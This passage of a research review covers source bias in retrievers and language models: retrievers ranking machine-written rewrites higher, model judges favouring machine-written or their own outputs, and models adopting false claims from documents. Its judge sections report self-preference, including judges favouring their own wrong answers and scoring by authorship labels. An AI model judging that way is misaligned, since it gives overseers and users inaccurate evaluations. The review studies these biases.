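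The 42.2 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Without MS MARCO training, Contriever favours human-written text on SciFact, so if human-written text is usually less predictable, we would expect agreement below half. The figure shows that not all neural retrievers prefer predictable text, but those trained with relevance supervision still might. The 46.1 per cent figure bears more directly on the dispute because that version of Contriever does favour machine-written text. With only 300 test queries, however, it is close enough to 50 per cent to be due to chance.

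There is also some doubt about the measure. BERT's word-predicting layer was designed to work on the output of BERT's own encoder, and retrieval training changes the encoder. *Perplexity Trap* reports that the layer still predicts words fairly well with the changed encoders, and that retrievers with better word prediction also rank passages better. Contriever was the exception to that pattern, so it may be a poor retriever to base the case on.

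Huang and colleagues looked for the effect in about 57.6 million query–passage pairs. Across five retrievers with relevance supervision, the correlation between a passage's perplexity and its score ranged from −0.033 to −0.021. The negative correlation fits the perplexity explanation and is statistically significant with so many pairs, but even at −0.033 it accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores.

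This is compatible with the correlations below −0.8 in the temperature experiment. Each point there is an average over a whole collection, and averaging removes the differences in topic that dominate individual scores, so a weak tendency can look very strong. A weak tendency can also matter in practice, because an original and its rewrite usually have similar scores and a small advantage may decide which ranks first.

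Still, the advantage from perplexity alone seems too small. On MS MARCO, machine-written passages have a perplexity about 0.27 standard deviations lower than human-written ones. Multiplied by the strongest correlation, this would raise their scores by roughly 0.01 standard deviations. (The calculation is crude, since it treats the correlation as a causal effect and assumes a straight-line relationship.)

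The measurements may all be right, but they don't show that perplexity is *the* cause of source bias. They fit better with the view that perplexity is one weak marker among several that distinguish machine-written text, and that retrievers have learned to favour some of those markers.

### What marked passages have in common

Relevance supervision could teach retrievers to reward such markers. Huang and colleagues compared the MS MARCO passages that people had marked as relevant to some query with the rest of the collection, then compared machine-written passages with human-written ones. They measured perplexity with the language model Llama 3, and word rarity by taking the median over a passage's words of log[N / (1 + df)], with N and df as in BM25. The differences are in standard deviations:

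| Comparison on MS MARCO | Perplexity | Word rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as relevant, against the rest | −0.214 | +0.047 |
| Machine-written, against human-written | −0.274 | +0.145 |

Passages marked relevant differ from unmarked ones in the same directions as machine text differs from human text. This is probably because people tend to mark clear, well-edited passages that answer the question, while the rest of the collection is more mixed. The differences are small. If perplexity followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen marked passage would be more predictable than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 56 per cent of the time. The unmarked passages also include some relevant ones that nobody judged, and they are not the exact negatives used to train any particular retriever.

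Contrastive training can turn even a small difference into part of the score. With unlimited data and a model free to learn any scoring function, the score that minimises the loss is, up to a constant for each query,

score = log [ p₊(m) / p₋(m) ] + log [ p₊(a | m) / p₋(a | m) ]

Here m is the passage's meaning, a is its surface features, which Huang and colleagues call artifacts, and p₊ and p₋ are the frequencies of these among the positives and negatives for the query. The first term rewards the right meaning. The second rewards surface features that are more common among positives than among negatives of the same meaning, and it is zero only if the features are equally common in both.

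Suppose that, among passages with a given meaning, 60 per cent of the positives and 50 per cent of the negatives are fluent (both figures are invented). Fluency then adds log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, to a passage's score, while clumsiness subtracts 0.22. An original and its rewrite have the same meaning, so their first terms cancel out. If the rewrite is fluent and the original clumsy, the rewrite scores 0.4 higher, although the training data contained no machine-written text.

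If this happens in real retrievers, rewriting should move a passage's vector in roughly the direction that separates positives from negatives. To test this, Huang and colleagues subtracted each original's vector from its rewrite's and averaged the differences to get a "machine direction". They did the same with positives and negatives from MS MARCO to get a "relevance direction". Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity between −0.11 and +0.11. On most collections, the similarity between the machine and relevance directions was above 0.11. The machine direction was also similar from one collection to another.

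Individual passages follow this direction only loosely. In one example from FEVER, a fact-checking collection, rewriting moved the passage's vector partly the opposite way (a cosine similarity of −0.22, against a collection average of 0.15). The alignment also doesn't prove where the preference came from, because a retriever that favoured machine-written text for some other reason might show it too. Experiments that change the training are more informative.

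### Before and after relevance supervision

The clearest case is Contriever, whose developers released versions with and without MS MARCO training. Xion and Nejdl tested both, and trained three other unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO themselves. These are the values of Relative Δ at the first place:

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
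| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever (All) | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Training on MS MARCO shifted rankings towards machine-written text in five of eight comparisons, though Xion and Nejdl write that it does so "consistently". In the other three, the retriever started with a very strong preference for machine-written text and moved towards human-written text. The preferences after training were more uniform than the shifts, with seven of the eight values negative, meaning that the retriever favoured machine-written text.

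Some of these values are also unreliable, because the training made the retrievers much worse at search. After training, the TQGen+ version of AugTriever put a relevant original first for only about 9 of the 300 SciFact queries and a relevant rewrite first for about 20, so its value of −75.9 is based on very little data. Contriever and the developers' own supervised version of E5 are better evidence because they still work well after training. That version of E5 had MS MARCO in its training mixture and has values of −22.7 and −29.4.

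Huang and colleagues also describe the shift as consistent. They trained three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO and tested them on 14 collections. The preference moved towards machine-written text in 34 of the 42 combinations. It moved towards human-written text in the other eight, where the retriever had favoured machine-written text before this training. On HotpotQA, for example, Contriever's ΔNDSR@5 went from −0.273 to −0.004.

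After training, 38 of the 42 values were negative. Contriever's average went from +0.02 to −0.07, E5's from −0.02 to −0.11 and SimCSE's from +0.17 to −0.09. Relevance supervision therefore seems to replace a retriever's original preference with a moderate one for machine-written text. If the original preference was stronger, training reduces it.

Other training data can have a very different effect. Xion and Nejdl trained the unsupervised Contriever on 30,000 query-passage pairs from NQ320K, once with the human-written passages and once with Llama 2's rewrites. After training on the human-written passages, the retriever ranked a relevant original first for 41.7 per cent of test queries and a relevant rewrite first for 14.6 per cent, and Relative Δ rose to +96.4. After training on the rewrites, Relative Δ fell to −49.7.

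In each run, all the training passages had the same kind of author, so a mismatch between positives and negatives doesn't easily explain this contrast. The retriever may favour the kind of text it was trained on, or may even have memorised particular passages, since the training and test queries draw on the same collection. But retrievers didn't always favour the kind of text they were trained on. AugTriever (TQGen+) still favoured human-written text after training on the rewrites of NQ320K (+16.1), and three of the four retrievers trained on SciFact's human-written passages leaned towards machine-written text at rank 1.

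The NQ320K result also seems to conflict with a test by Huang and colleagues of DPR, a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K. DPR favoured machine-written text on all 14 collections, with an average ΔNDSR@5 of −0.263, more than twice the average for any of the five MS MARCO retrievers they tested. The two experiments differ in starting model, passages and probably negatives, and no one has yet changed these one at a time. Until someone does, the choice of training collection is a poor guide to the preference a retriever will learn.

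### Changing the negatives

If a mismatch between positives and negatives causes source bias, then removing the mismatch should reduce it. Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT on MS MARCO several times and changing only the negatives. In-batch negatives are positives for other queries, so they should have much the same surface features as the positive. Hard negatives from the whole collection should differ more. The table gives averages over 14 collections:

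| Negatives | ΔNDSR@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| In-batch plus one hard negative | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One hard negative only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Hard negatives from other queries' positives | −0.023 | 0.478 |

When retrievers are trained with in-batch negatives alone, their average preference for machine-written text is about a quarter of what it is with the standard mixture in the second row. All runs used the same base model and positives, so a preference inherited from BERT's language modelling cannot alone explain the difference.

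In-batch negatives are also easier to tell from the positive, because they usually concern another topic, and this might be why the bias fell. The experiment in the last row controls for this by using BM25 to find hard negatives only among passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries. The average preference was again −0.023, which suggests that hard negatives create bias mainly because of where they come from. The control isn't perfect, since the best match in a smaller pool is probably an easier negative, and Huang and colleagues accept that they cannot exclude such factors. They call relevance supervision a plausible contributor to source bias and not its only cause.

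Some bias remains with matched negatives, especially on TREC-COVID (−0.182 with in-batch negatives). The average is small partly because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. The average absolute preference falls only by about half, from 0.099 to 0.050.

Reducing the bias this way slightly lowers accuracy, with average NDCG@5 falling from 0.493 to 0.475. There is no loss on MS MARCO itself, but on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, the score drops from 0.418 to 0.350. For someone who is training a retriever anyway, choosing hard negatives from other queries' positives gives the same average reduction in bias with slightly less loss of accuracy (an average NDCG@5 of 0.478).

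### Removing the machine direction

A retriever's operator can also reduce the bias without retraining. Huang and colleagues subtracted from every passage's vector v the part that lies along the machine direction n, a vector of length 1:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

Passages then no longer differ along that direction, so it can't affect their scores. To check whether the correction works on new material, the researchers estimated n only from collections other than the one they were testing, using 100 pairs of originals and rewrites from each.

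On five collections, 10 per cent of the average bias remained after the correction for ANCE, 48 per cent for RetroMAE, 52 per cent for coCondenser, 65 per cent for TAS-B and 67 per cent for DRAGON. ANCE's figure is low partly because biases in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Over all 14 collections, its average bias fell to 13 per cent of the original, but on SciFact the correction turned a slight preference for machine-written text (−0.025) into a larger one for human-written text (+0.095). Ignoring sign, about 39 per cent of ANCE's bias remained. The correction also reduced the bias on newer text, in 23 of 25 combinations where Qwen3-32B had written the rewrites.

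In the same study, removing the machine direction left 51 per cent of the bias on average across the five collections, and CDC left 65 per cent. CDC corrects only for perplexity, so its partial success is consistent with perplexity being one of several features involved. Removing the machine direction also leaves about half or more of the bias in most of the retrievers, so a single direction doesn't capture all of those features.

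Huang and colleagues report no accuracy figures for retrievers after this correction. Those figures are especially important here because the machine direction overlaps with the relevance direction, so removing it may also remove information the retriever needs to find relevant passages.

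## Do language models that read and judge text favour machine-written text?

Language models favour machine-written text in some tasks but not others. A model that chooses between two descriptions of the same item usually picks the machine-written one, and more often than people do. A model that answers a question from two passages shows no such general preference, though it may favour a passage that a model wrote to fit the question. Models that grade answers often give their own the highest scores, but much of that advantage disappears once researchers control for quality. These results all concern texts without source labels. When the author is labelled, models seem to judge a text more favourably if the label is "human" than if it is "AI".

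### Answering from two passages

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models two passages that supported different answers and traced which passage each model's answer came from. One was the Wikipedia passage that Contriever ranked first for the question. The other was written by a language model from the question alone, so it could contain mistakes. The researchers kept the passages about equally long and put them in random order.

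So that they could tell which passage an answer came from, they first had the model answer each question twice, once from each passage alone. They kept a question only if each answer appeared in its passage and exactly one of the two was correct. For GPT-4, this left 1,883 of 12,367 questions from Natural Questions. The retrieved passage had the correct answer for 763 of them.

GPT-4 answered all of those 763 questions correctly when given only the retrieved passage. When the prompt also included the generated passage, it answered only 17.7 per cent correctly. GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 did about as badly on their own sets of questions, at 14.9 to 21.5 per cent. On questions where the generated passage was the correct one, GPT-4 was right 91.3 per cent of the time.

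Models may favour their own passages because those passages repeat what the models already know. To test this, Tan and colleagues also asked each question without any passage, and kept only the questions where this answer differed from those given with the generated passage and with the retrieved one. On 457 such questions, 67.8 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers matched the generated passage, 12.9 per cent matched the retrieved one and 0.9 per cent matched its answer without a passage, so agreement with what the model already knew can't be the main cause of the preference.

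The researchers point instead to two properties of the generated passages, both of which human-written text can also have. First, generated passages share more words with the question than retrieved ones do, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. The researchers tried to vary the similarity directly, but couldn't get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it. Second, generated passages are complete, whereas search systems cut articles into blocks of about 100 words. To test the effect of this, the researchers let the models write longer passages and cut them to the same length. They measured the preference as the share of answers from generated passages minus the share from retrieved ones, divided by the sum of the two. On Natural Questions, cutting the passages reduced the preference from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22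 for the larger Llama 2.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, removed most of these differences by using rewrites, as the retrieval studies do. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrased 1,000 human-written passages from each of two collections. The researchers then put the true answer in one version and a false one in the other, and recorded how often the model's answer came from the true passage:

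| Model and collection | Human passage true, own passage false | Own passage true, human passage false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 2, MS MARCO | 67.3% | 68.0% |

Who had written the true passage made a difference of less than one percentage point. Position bias was much larger. The models used whichever passage came first in 54 to 69 per cent of cases.

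Chen and colleagues also had the models write passages directly from a question and its answer, which is closer to what Tan and colleagues did. GPT-3.5 favoured these passages 86 per cent of the time on Natural Questions and 75 per cent on MS MARCO, while Llama 2 favoured them only 38 and 57 per cent of the time. The test used just 100 passages and relied on the model's own report of which passage it had used, which is weaker evidence than tracing the answer. But it suggests that, for GPT-3.5 at least, the 2024 finding was mostly due to the passages being written to answer the question.

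The models in both studies date from 2023. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites a newer study by Ross and colleagues, which found that a passage helps a model if it still contains the answer, whether or not the passage comes from the model's own family.

### Choosing between two descriptions

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had five models choose between items based on a short text about each. The items were 109 products with their advertisements, 100 scientific papers with their abstracts and 250 films with their plot summaries. Each item had one text by a person and one by each of the same five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers asked the models which product, paper or film to recommend, without mentioning who had written the texts.

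Models might choose machine-written texts because they are better. As a check, the researchers hired 13 assistants, six for each kind of item, to make the same choices without knowing the authors. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written text:

| Item | GPT-4 text, people | GPT-4 text, models | GPT-3.5 text, people | GPT-3.5 text, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
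| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues argue that if good prose were a real sign of a good product, it should sway the human assistants too, so the rate at which the assistants chose machine-written text is a plausible upper limit on the effect of quality. They define the bias as the gap between models and people. The 53-point gap for GPT-4's advertisements therefore reflects both the models' preference for machine-written advertisements and the assistants' preference for human-written ones, which they chose 64 per cent of the time.

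The other gaps are smaller, and six people per dataset are too few to measure them precisely. The assistants could also say they had no preference, whereas the prompts asked the models to choose. The researchers call the human test preliminary.

The film results have a further weakness because the models had only each film's title and year, and had to write the plot from memory. The human and machine summaries may therefore differ in content as well as style. For the products, the models wrote from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement, and for the papers they had the full text.

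Position bias also affected these choices. When GPT-4 had written the machine text, Llama chose the first product 73 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first film equally often. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, but position bias can still hide a preference. Suppose a model takes the first option in 80 per cent of cases regardless of content, and picks the machine-written text in 90 per cent of the rest. It would pick the machine-written text 58 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90).

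Żatuchin went back to the published counts to see how often this happened. In the runs that recorded positions, order alone decided a median of 40 per cent of the items. Llama chose its own product descriptions over human ones in 63 per cent of trials, but in 83 per cent of the items where it made the same choice in both orders. (The higher figure isn't a corrected rate for all items, because it leaves out those where the model had little preference.)

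Żatuchin mainly tested whether each model favoured its own text over other models' texts. The same five models wrote and chose the texts, so he could compare how each model treated its own texts and the others', allowing for each writer's general appeal and each chooser's general leaning. Across the three datasets, a model's own text had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6). His simulations suggest that the design would have detected a five-point advantage 97 per cent of the time. These models therefore seem to share a preference for machine-written text, with little or no extra preference for their own. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which has a commercial interest in this question.

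### Do judges favour their own answers?

Developers often use language models to score the answers of other models, and sometimes a model scores its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use "self-preference" to mean that a model favours its own outputs over texts by people and other models, and "self-recognition" to mean that it can tell its outputs apart from those texts. In their experiments on summaries, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But they point out that a model can favour its own text without recognising it.

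Language models could favour machine-written text because it is familiar to them. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that model judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to that model, so it would score higher even if the model didn't recognise it as its own.

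A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. In an invented example, model A solves 80 per cent of a set of problems and model B solves 60 per cent, independently of each other. A alone is right on 32 per cent of the problems and B alone on 12 per cent. If A judges the problems that only one model solved, without error or bias, it will choose its own answer 73 per cent of the time.

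Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge favours its own answer and that answer is objectively better, from harmful self-preference, where its answer is worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. But when stronger models made a mistake, they favoured their own wrong answer more than weaker models did. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

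Even the harmful part may not be a preference for the model's own work. A judge that got a problem wrong probably finds the problem hard, so it may also accept other people's wrong answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, subtract this effect by comparing the judge with itself:

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks a similar model's wrong answer)

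If a judge picks its own wrong answers in 40 per cent of cases and those of an equally capable model in 35 per cent (these figures are also invented), its self-preference is 5 points, not 40. Later papers summarise the results differently. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, write that about 90 per cent of the measured self-preference came from the judges' uncertainty, while Żatuchin writes that about half of the previously reported cases remain after the test. Both may be right, since an effect can shrink greatly and still be detectable in many cases.

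Most answers that models judge cannot be checked against a known solution, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the verdicts of three other language models as the standard of quality. This partly separates quality from bias. But if models share a bias towards machine-written text, as the product experiments suggest, the three reference models' verdicts will reflect that bias, and it will be counted as quality.

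Chae and colleagues gave ten models from nine developers the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked each to select the 20 most useful for a story. Although the models all chose from the same wording, a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. Each model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them.

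Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how strictly each judge scored, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores.

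That exclusion matters. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the advantage differ between them also found no significant average advantage, but it found large differences between judges. An average near zero can therefore result from some judges favouring themselves and others doing the opposite. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found this pattern. By Żatuchin's account, eight of its 20 judges favoured their own answers over others of equal quality, and nine favoured the others.

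Some studies still report large effects. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models screen résumés and reported a self-preference of 68 to 88 per cent over human-written ones, even after controlling for quality. A comparison with human text alone can't show that a model favours its *own* writing, because a model that favours machine-written text in general would give the same result. But Xu and colleagues also report that models preferred their own résumés to those written by other models, a preference Żatuchin did not find for products, papers and films.

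Models may also favour text from related models. Żatuchin reports that in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, judges never scored their own answers but still gave answers from their own model family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. He sees a similar pattern in the reading experiments by Tan and colleagues. On their scale from −1 to 1, the average preference for a generated passage was 0.60 when the reading model had written it, 0.56 when a model from the same family had and 0.39 when an unrelated model had.

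### When a label names the author

Chae and colleagues then added labels. For each judge, they paired selections of its own with selections by other models that it had scored about equally without labels. They presented every selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. These are the average scores:

| Actual author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
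|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, whoever had made the selection. The rows differ very little, as expected, because the researchers had matched the pairs on quality. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with no label, six raised their scores under "own" and lowered them under "another language model". GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under "another language model", and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores under "own".

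The effect is weaker and less consistent on longer texts. When the same models scored research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Language models seem to favour documents labelled as human-written. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), Abolghasemi and colleagues labelled the documents in a RAG prompt as the work of a human or a language model, then asked Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 to answer and cite their sources. The labels shifted all three models' citations towards the documents labelled as human. The result was similar when random personal names replaced "Human" and "AI" replaced "LLM", so it doesn't depend on one pair of words.

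Chae and colleagues cite a study of model judges by Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) with similar results. The judges most favoured texts labelled "expert", followed by "human", "LLM" and "unknown". Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, also find that the stated source of a text systematically changes how models evaluate it.

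Language models can therefore favour a text for its machine-written style but mark it down when it is labelled as machine-written. In the Leeds example, the property website's summary might do well against the newspaper article in an unlabelled comparison, but badly once the prompt identifies it as machine-written. The evidence on style and on labels comes from different models and tasks, so it doesn't show which effect would be stronger. It also doesn't show whether a judge would rank its own work above a person's if both were labelled, because Chae and colleagues didn't use a human label.

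### Separating style, quality and recognition

Researchers can isolate the effect of style by having a third model rewrite both texts in the same style and measuring how much of the preference remains. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* did this and found that self-preference fell by a third to a half. Some of that drop could be due to quality if the rewriting also evened out real differences in quality between the answers.

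Recognition is harder to isolate. Researchers could ask the judge whether it wrote each text, then compare the texts it identified correctly with those it got wrong. If recognition causes self-preference, the judge should favour texts it identifies as its own, even when it is wrong. The experiment by Chae and colleagues shows that scores can depend on stated authorship even when the label is false, but judges are not usually told who wrote a text. Żatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models, so recognition is unlikely to explain self-preference in general.

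To control for quality, a study needs either checkable answers or a comparison with the mistakes of an equally capable model. The number of models also matters. Żatuchin calculates that a study with five models and 200 trials for each pairing of writer and judge would detect a five-point preference for a model's own text only 66 per cent of the time. Increasing the trials to 3,000 per pairing would raise this to 85 per cent, while keeping 200 trials but using eight models would raise it to 86 per cent. He recommends including several models from each developer, so that researchers can distinguish a model's preference for its own text from a preference for text by other models from the same developer.

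## When does a model believe a document over what it learned in training?

A language model usually follows a document that contradicts what it learned in training if the document is coherent and is the only evidence in the prompt. It keeps its own answer more often when it assigns that answer a high probability, when the document's claim is implausible, or when a second passage supports what it learned. These are tendencies, and the wording of the question alone can change how often a model follows the document by tens of percentage points.

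### The standard experiment

Researchers first ask the model a question without a document and record the answer. They then write or edit a document that supports a different answer, put it in the prompt and ask again. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that names Germany as the enemy of the United States in the First World War, then receives a passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan. The model's second answer may match the document, its first answer or neither.

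The following rate is the share of questions on which the second answer matches the document. The keeping rate is the share on which the model repeats its first answer. Longpre and colleagues combine the two:

memorisation ratio = keeping rate / (keeping rate + following rate)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then reads documents that contradict its answers. It follows the document on 60 questions, keeps its answer on 25 and says something else on 15. The following rate is 60 per cent, the keeping rate is 25 per cent and the memorisation ratio is 25/(25 + 60), or 29 per cent. The ratio ignores the other 15 answers, so it can hide differences between models. In *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 had almost the same ratio when the document was wrong (28 and 27 per cent), but Llama 3 gave neither answer in 26 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 14 per cent.

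To test what a model learned in training, researchers need to question it in a separate prompt without the document. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) asks for the model's own answer with the document already in the prompt, and warns that this is not a context-free answer. The model must also know something for the document to contradict. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found that when asked who wrote a book, small models almost never gave a memorised answer over the document's. But GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the authors without a document either, so their results don't show that they favour documents over what they learned in training.

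### Why early and later results disagreed

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early language model, to answer questions from a passage. They then replaced the answer throughout each passage with another name of the same type. A model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the new name more than half the time, and gave the original up to 20 per cent of the time. A model trained on news questions gave the original up to 75 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that such models are unlikely to favour retrieved text over what they learned in training.

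Much of that "memory", however, came from the question-answering training. In one set of results, the memorisation ratio was 29.5 per cent on the training questions, 27.1 per cent on new questions whose answers had appeared in that training, and 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers had not.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, doubted the edited passages because replacing a name can leave text such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where everything except the new name still describes Washington. They instead asked each of eight models for an answer and supporting background, then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. A second model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also showed each model its own background text and dropped the questions on which it then changed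 its answer, removing 2 to 17 per cent of the questions about named entities.

The models mostly kept their own answers when the passages were made by name-swapping, as in 2021, but were highly receptive to the false answer when the passages were newly written. Because the models were the same in both cases, the quality of the counter-evidence explains much of the disagreement between the early and later results.

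When the prompt contained one passage that contradicted a model's answer and another that supported it, the model tended to keep its answer. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it isn't obviously irrational, because the model's memory and one of the two passages favoured the answer. The supporting passage came from the model's own memory and so added no independent evidence, but nothing in the prompt revealed that.

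Fouilhé and colleagues later tested the effect of coherence on 31 models. They replaced a bare false statement ("The capital of Poland is London") with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (word pieces) that elaborated on it. The probability of the false answer rose in every model, by between 0.01 and 0.57, with a median of 0.19. The passage's length may be part of the reason. In Pythia 2.8B, adding an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate at which the model followed the statement from 29 to 93 per cent. But similar filler lowered that rate by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral-3 models, so length can't explain why the coherent passage raised the probability in every model.

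### Implausible claims and confident answers

ClashEval includes cases where the model is right and the document is wrong, as well as the reverse. If every document were wrong, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them all. Wu and colleagues collected about 1,300 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers by varying amounts, changing numbers, for example, to between a tenth of the true value and ten times it.

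| Model | Document wrong, model right: follows | Document wrong, model right: keeps | Document right, model wrong: follows | Document right, model wrong: keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
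| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

All six models accepted most corrections. They differed far more in how often they accepted errors, with GPT-4o doing so about twice as often as Claude Opus. (The paper's text gives Claude Opus error rates of 15.7 and 2.1 per cent, half of those in its table, apparently because the text counts the errors as a share of both kinds of case together.)

The further a document's claim was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation; the correct dose was 30 mg. It adopted the document's dose when that was 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 3 or 300 mg. This tendency offers some protection against absurd errors but very little against a plausible wrong dose.

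Models also switched to the document's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their first answer, and this held in all six subject areas. Adding four more documents to the prompt made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the false claim, but their overall accuracy fell because they more often gave an answer that was neither their first answer nor the document's.

### Newer models

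Fouilhé and colleagues compared 31 models, including Qwen3 at up to 32 billion parameters and Ministral-3 at up to 14 billion. Larger models more often kept their memorised answers when a document contradicted them (a rank correlation of 0.53 with size). The average rate also varied by subject, from 58 per cent for countries' official languages to 7 per cent for companies' headquarters, though the models had also memorised fewer facts of some kinds.

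Wording could have a larger effect than both. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question "What is the capital of Poland?" with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 points, although the paper's abstract gives the largest effect as 80. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

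This may be why general statements about the subject still conflict. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, writes that models often ignore context that contradicts their memory, while ClashEval shows that they accept too much of it. The same model can do both under different prompts.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested a more recent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. Their contexts were short lists of linked facts from Wikidata instead of prose. They took questions that a model answered correctly without a context and added one containing a false answer. Qwen3.5 then answered only 8.2 per cent of them correctly, and Llama 12.0 per cent. Llama gave a wrong answer about 20 per cent of the time and no definite answer in the remaining cases, so failing to answer correctly did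 not always mean believing the false context. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of 2026.

### Memory, documents and users

In a conversation, the user may also state a belief. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested how models handle conflicts between their memory, documents and users' statements, using 1,221 multiple-choice questions of everyday knowledge and 1,319 school mathematics problems. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, eight Llama 3 and 3.1 models, and the Qwen3 family. The total of 27 models counts Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, separately from its ordinary mode.

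Each question came in 13 versions. One contained no outside claim. Four added a single claim, either from the user or from documents and either right or wrong. The other eight contained a claim from each source, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. A typical pair is "The answer is bank, I assume" and "The answer is bank, documents say". The study also used a longer form, in which GPT-4o worked the answer into a full sentence based on the question, with the same content for both sources. No version included an actual document, so the study measures the effect of *attributing* a claim to documents.

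To estimate the influence of each source, Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, where p is the probability of a correct final answer:

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β_P·P + δ_U·U + β_U·U·U₊ + δ_D·D + β_D·D·D₊

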